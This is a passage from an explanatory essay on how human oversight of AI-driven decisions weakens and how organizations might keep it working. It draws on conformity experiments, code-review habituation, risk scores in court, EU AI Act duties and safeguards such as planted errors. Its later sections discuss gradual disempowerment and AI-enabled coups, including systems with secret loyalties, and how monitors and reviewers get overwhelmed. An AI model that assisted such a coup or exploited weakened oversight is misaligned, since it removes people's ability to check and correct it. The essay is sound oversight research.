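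On factual questions, people who faced three opponents from the start changed their opinions about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than people who gradually lost their supporters. People with two supporters changed least. Differences on value questions were smaller and less consistent, whereas Franzen and Mader found a large effect when people faced a human group on political questions. The study doesn't repeat Asch's test of an ally, because a participant with two supporters was in the majority.

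By the end, participants whose supporters gradually deserted them had gained more confidence than those who kept their two supporters, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But some participants became suspicious and resisted when agents switched sides without explanation.

People who resist AI may still adopt its view once that view has spread through their group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants judged whether partners from an earlier task had been human or AI and rated how willing they were to adopt the views each had expressed. They resisted views they thought came from an AI, but were drawn to views close to the group's norm. A new caseworker who distrusts software might still follow the software's score if all her colleagues do, because she would see it as the office's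 opinion.

### AI as the dissenter

An AI system could also argue the dissenting side. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups with junior members in which a language model played devil's advocate. The junior members felt slightly safer speaking up, but the increase was not statistically significant. One said afterward that the model had made them feel less alone in disagreeing.

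Nemeth's results suggest that a model instructed to disagree may not help much, because it is playing a role. A second, independently built model that reaches its own conclusion is more like a real dissenter. The benefits office could show its caseworkers both models' scores, and a disagreement might prompt them to open the file. But if both models had learned from the same past decisions, they could make the same mistake about farm workers, and their agreement would make that mistake harder to challenge. Lee and Lee recommend that interfaces show whether AI agents share sources, so that people don't mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

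### From the laboratory to the office

Most people in these experiments were among strangers and risked only a little money or dignity. Workplace pressure could well be stronger. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes an experiment in which conformity reached 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own social group and 8% when it belonged to another. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication that found a difference in the same direction. Colleagues who share an office and a manager are probably more like a majority from one's own group. However, Asch (1956) notes in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that at one college the majority often included acquaintances, and sometimes friends, of the person he was testing.

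Some features of casework should make people more independent than Asch's students, who had to answer aloud and at once. A caseworker can phone the farm, think about it overnight and override the score at her own desk, where her colleagues may never notice. Conformity seems more likely in panels and team meetings, or where a manager publishes everyone's override rates.

An ally may also help less when objecting can end someone's career. In interviews, some of Asch's most compliant students said they had decided that they were wrong and the group was right, and some had tried to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. A second dissenter relieves both worries but can't protect anyone from being punished by a manager. Two naviHealth coordinators who exceeded the 1% margin could both have faced discipline. Asch's exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to an office, but his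 finding that people hold out better when they aren't alone is more likely to apply there, especially where people keep quiet out of self-doubt.

None of these experiments measured groupthink in an organization that runs on AI recommendations, and the cases in Esser's review are older decisions by governments, companies and other bodies. An agency that already planted wrong recommendations could test part of the idea by comparing how many a team stops when its only open objector is at work and when she is on vacation, excluding those she would have handled herself. It would also make this comparison for colleagues who seldom object, because any absence leaves the others with more files to read. If the team missed more errors only when the objector was away, her presence had been helping the others to object. A two-week vacation would probably understate the effect of losing her permanently,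 since the influence of Asch's departing ally lasted for a while after he left the room.

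## Whether oversight weakens, and what can keep it working

An organization can regain the objection it has lost, so the argument's last premise, that nothing restores it, is false if taken literally. Michigan's unemployment agency put staff back on its fraud findings, Australia's government stopped relying on averaged incomes, and a British court exposed the faults in Horizon. But these corrections took 23 months in Michigan, more than four years in Australia and about twenty years in Britain. Suppose the benefits office loses 30 sound overrides a month when Ruth resigns. If correction took as long as it did in Michigan, the office would send out 690 wrong refusals that she would have stopped. If it took as long as it did in Australia, the office would send out 1,560.

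The premise is more plausible as a claim that objection returns, but too late for most of the people it would have helped. Few researchers have followed the same overseers for long enough to test this.

### Code reviewers over seven months

The most useful study of this kind concerns software. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI coding agents propose changes to a project and a person decides whether to accept them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Both halves contain the same people, so reviewers leaving can't explain the difference.

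In January, the reviewers approved 31% of the agents' proposals and 38% of those written by people. By June, they approved the agents' proposals about 10 percentage points more often than people's. General leniency alone doesn't explain this reversal, and the agents' proposals had not become smaller. The reviewers' comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

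Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers inspected the code less closely after many good experiences. Their main evidence is the drop in comments, which was largest among people whose approvals rose. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would find fewer problems to comment on. The developers updated all four main agents that year, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly.

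The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval, while the date added little. This is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation, because an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. More than a quarter of the 400 reviewers became less approving. The sample also excludes over 2,000 people who reviewed fewer than ten proposals, some of whom may have stopped because they disliked the proposals.

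The study therefore shows that the staff who stayed objected less, but not that they caught a smaller share of the errors. Other evidence on changes over time is thinner. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, but studied the quality of the tutors' work life. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, conclude from 14 interviews with experts that as agents prove useful, operators check them less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This conclusion is informed opinion, and it fits the pattern in the GitHub data but doesn't establish what caused it.

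Some people check less on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they examined AI output more closely when a task was important and accepted it more readily when little depended on it. Others realized only afterward that they had not been paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a reflex long before a visible failure, so a year without visible failures is weak evidence of good oversight.

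### Judges who returned to their old habits

The longest records come from American courts, where people came to rely less on risk scores over time. After Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, the share of defendants released without posting money rose by 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020).

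Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent crimes, a low score produced a recommendation to keep them out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases. Even so, defendants who scored just low enough to receive it were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

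Many of the judges' departures from the tool favored young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. Virginia's judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so even though the score counted it against defendants. If they had followed the tool completely, the incarceration rate for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4.

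That doesn't make them better at predicting crime, and the bail study found that most judges predicted it less accurately than a risk score. The courts show that people can stay independent for years, but staying independent is not the same as catching errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found no sign that they rely too much on risk scores, but it too called for longer studies.

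Judges had advantages that Ruth lacks. They decided every case themselves, so a recommendation could not take effect just because they were too busy to review it. They also had legal authority, high professional standing and fixed terms. Stevenson and Doleac expect risk scores to have little effect on judges unless departing from the recommendation carries a meaningful penalty. NaviHealth had such a penalty and Virginia did not, which may explain much of the difference between them.

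Even so, fear of blame affected the judges. For sex offenders, Virginia's tool could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated. Several judges told the researchers that they could cite a low score if someone they had released committed another crime. An AI system can therefore discourage risky decisions, but it can also make them easier to defend.

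### Employers that brought people back

Some companies have reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

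The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, while the AI continued to handle most inquiries.

| Case | Source of pressure | Who felt the failure | What returned |
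|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky and Virginia courts | Judges' own authority | Defendants and the public | Judges' earlier habits |
| Commonwealth Bank | A union and a tribunal | Customers, and staff working overtime | 45 jobs |
| Klarna | Dissatisfied customers | Customers and the company | Some human agents |
| Michigan's unemployment agency | A lawsuit and the federal government | Claimants | Human checks on fraud findings |

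Job security mattered in the courts and a union mattered at the bank, but Klarna's reversal seems to have required neither. Managers at both the bank and Klarna soon had to deal with the failure, because callers who can't get help call again or take their business elsewhere. A claimant wrongly refused benefits can't choose another county office, and each refusal clears a file from the caseworker's desk. Ruth's managers might therefore see shorter queues even as the model made more mistakes.

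The two companies brought staff back to answer customers, not to oversee the AI. Neither company said it had rehired people to check the AI's answers or had brought back its critics. Because reversals make news, these examples also don't show how often companies change their minds.

### When institutions no longer need people

All of these corrections depended on somebody whom the organization could not ignore. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove that dependence across a whole society. Their argument has roughly these premises:

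1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, buy things and cooperate.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push organizations to use the substitute, even if their leaders have doubts.
4. Organizations that need people less will pay less attention to what people want.
5. People won't be able to use one institution to correct another, because they will be losing influence over all of them.

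They conclude that humanity could lose control of its institutions, perhaps permanently, without any AI system trying to seize power. The benefits office illustrates the first premise. The county has to take a strike threat seriously if it can't process 4,000 claims a month without caseworkers, but if the software can do the whole job, a strike would save the county money.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them, which suggests that votes and legal rights can protect people the economy doesn't need. But nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it depends on hardly anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues can reply that retired people live among workers, soldiers and taxpayers whom the state still needs.

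States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes offer some evidence on whether oversight weakens when governments depend less on their citizens. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic, although many political scientists have argued that it lets governments ignore their citizens. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. If the comparison with AI holds, strong institutions may survive when governments need their citizens less, especially if those institutions exist beforehand. Oil states still need police and civil servants, though, so they test only part of the argument.

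AI could also restore some objections. If an assistant can draft a good appeal in a minute, many more claimants will be able to challenge a refusal, and their appeals could replace some of Ruth's overrides. How much this helps depends on who decides the appeals, since an agency could use the same model to reject them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the most extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues worry most about systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group gaining sole access to the most capable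 AI.

Suppose each person needed to carry out an order has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If automation cuts the number of people needed from 100 to five, the chance of at least one refusal falls from 87% to 10%. A leader who chose the five most loyal people would face even less resistance, so filtering and automation would reinforce each other. In reality, one refusal rarely stops an order, and people influence one another, as Asch's students did. The calculation shows only how quickly the chance of any refusal falls when fewer people are needed.

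An obvious objection is that people often obey despite their doubts, as many of the officials who ran Robodebt did. AI systems could be more reliable than people if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues recommend rules and independent audits to ensure that AI won't assist a coup. Refusal would then depend on the people who train and audit the systems, so they would need protection from the leaders who give the orders. Such training would also do little for Ruth's claimants, because denying a claim by mistake is usually lawful.

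### Legal duties to keep people in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A European agency that gave its caseworkers one minute to check a refusal would struggle to show that it had given them the necessary support.

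These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. The Act generally doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such rules don't address whether anyone can realistically do what they require at each decision. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or protects an overseer whose manager dislikes her overrides.

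Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then make a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt, and shift blame for the system's mistakes from the agency and its supplier to the caseworker. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but lack its substance.

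Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its oversight plan works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. This review would have suited Robodebt, because the scheme's main fault was visible before it began. But careful review takes time, and delay also harms claimants if the existing staff make more mistakes than the algorithm would.

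Weak oversight may also be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff were involved as when the computer acted alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed. The errors that remained with staff involved fit Green's view that involving a person doesn't make a system acceptable, but they are a weak reason to remove the person.

### Which safeguards organizations have tried

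Organizations have tried several ways to keep human checks working, though mostly outside AI.

| Safeguard | Closest established practice | Use with overseers of AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Fake weapons in airport X-ray images | Mainly research experiments |
| Judging the quality of overrides | Audits of professional decisions | Research on judges and recruiters |
| Protection for good-faith overrides | Confidential incident reports in aviation | No well-known example |
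| Reviewers outside management | Ombudsmen and independent appeals | Some, mostly after a complaint |
| Periods of unaided work | Manual flying by airline pilots | Research in medicine |
| Exit rates by override history | None | No well-known example |

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. The practice might improve attention as well as measure it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in an artificial baggage screening task missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planted errors make mistakes less rare, so they might help caseworkers notice the real ones.

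This would take little extra work. Suppose the benefits office added eight wrong recommendations a month to each caseworker's 400 files and blocked any resulting letters. It would need about 96 results to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of planted errors that staff catch. The office would reach that number in five weeks, but a single caseworker would take a year. The office should therefore use the results to judge its procedures rather than to rank its staff.

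Planted errors show only whether people catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes. If the county planted only arithmetic mistakes, it might conclude that oversight was excellent while reviewers missed every wrong refusal of a farm worker. Past objections are a good source of ideas for what to plant, starting with Ruth's overrides.

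*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for the leading AI developers, where AI monitors already do most of the checking and send suspicious cases to people. Testers would plant flaws and count how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has yet run such a test of the reviewers, or at least published one.

The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to a person's correction. This matters because even careful reviewers can fall behind. If monitors flag 500 actions a day and reviewers can examine 400, the backlog reaches 3,000 after a month, and each new flag waits more than a week. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

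Tracking the errors that come to light anyway is cheaper than auditing overrides. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work and when any defect came to light. A benefits agency could likewise calculate the share of known errors that caseworkers caught before the letters went out. This measure would miss most of the wrong refusals in Ruth's office. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends also checking whether reviewers could change the outcome.

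### Making it safer and easier to object

Aviation offers the best precedent for protecting people who speak up. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA program have usually avoided a penalty. The program has given regulators and airlines a huge number of hazard reports. But a rule for people who override an AI would have to protect them for making decisions rather than for reporting mistakes.

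Such a rule could lower the reviewer's threshold for overriding, which equal blame and a time-consuming form set at 75% in the earlier model of her incentives. If the agency stops blaming her for overrides that prove wrong, the threshold falls to 50%. If it also halves the paperwork, the threshold falls to 25%. A 25% threshold is right if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the two errors are equally bad, many of the extra overrides will do harm. To limit that harm, an agency could protect every reasoned override but send the doubtful ones to a second reader.

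Reducing the paperwork also has a drawback. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and a county that did so might need more caseworkers. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval be responsible for oversight. In the benefits office, that would exclude a manager whose bonus depends on the number of finished claims.

An outside reviewer needs information that the organization can't control, which Australia's Ombudsman lacked. The county could let an independent reviewer draw 200 refusals a month at random and read the full files. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 67 hours, less than half a full-time job. If 5% of refusals were wrong, she would find about ten a month, and would soon notice if most of them came from farm workers. She would correct few cases herself, so the county would also need a rule requiring it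 to investigate what she found.

Periods of unaided work are meant to preserve skill. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation doesn't maintain their manual skills. In the benefits office, unaided work could harm claimants. If caseworkers alone decide 80% of claims correctly and the model decides 95% correctly, deciding 200 claims a month without the model would add 30 mistakes a month.

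The office could avoid most of that harm by having caseworkers record their own decisions before they see the score. They would get the same practice, and a second reader would examine the roughly 46 claims on which they and the model disagreed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment, citing an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced their overreliance on it. But users may dislike such systems, and an employer under pressure to finish claims may be quick to switch the feature off.

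Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. Nobody has shown that rotation works for this purpose, and it could backfire in casework. Ruth recognizes bad scores for farm workers because she has handled their claims for years, and a caseworker who moved every six months might never learn to.

The remaining proposal is to publish staff departure rates by override history. It is the only one of these safeguards that would measure filtering directly, and most organizations already have the data. But few offices have enough objectors to produce a reliable figure, and in a small office the numbers would identify people. A regulator could instead combine records from many agencies. Forty agencies with five frequent overriders each would provide 200, about the number needed to detect a doubling of the departure rate.
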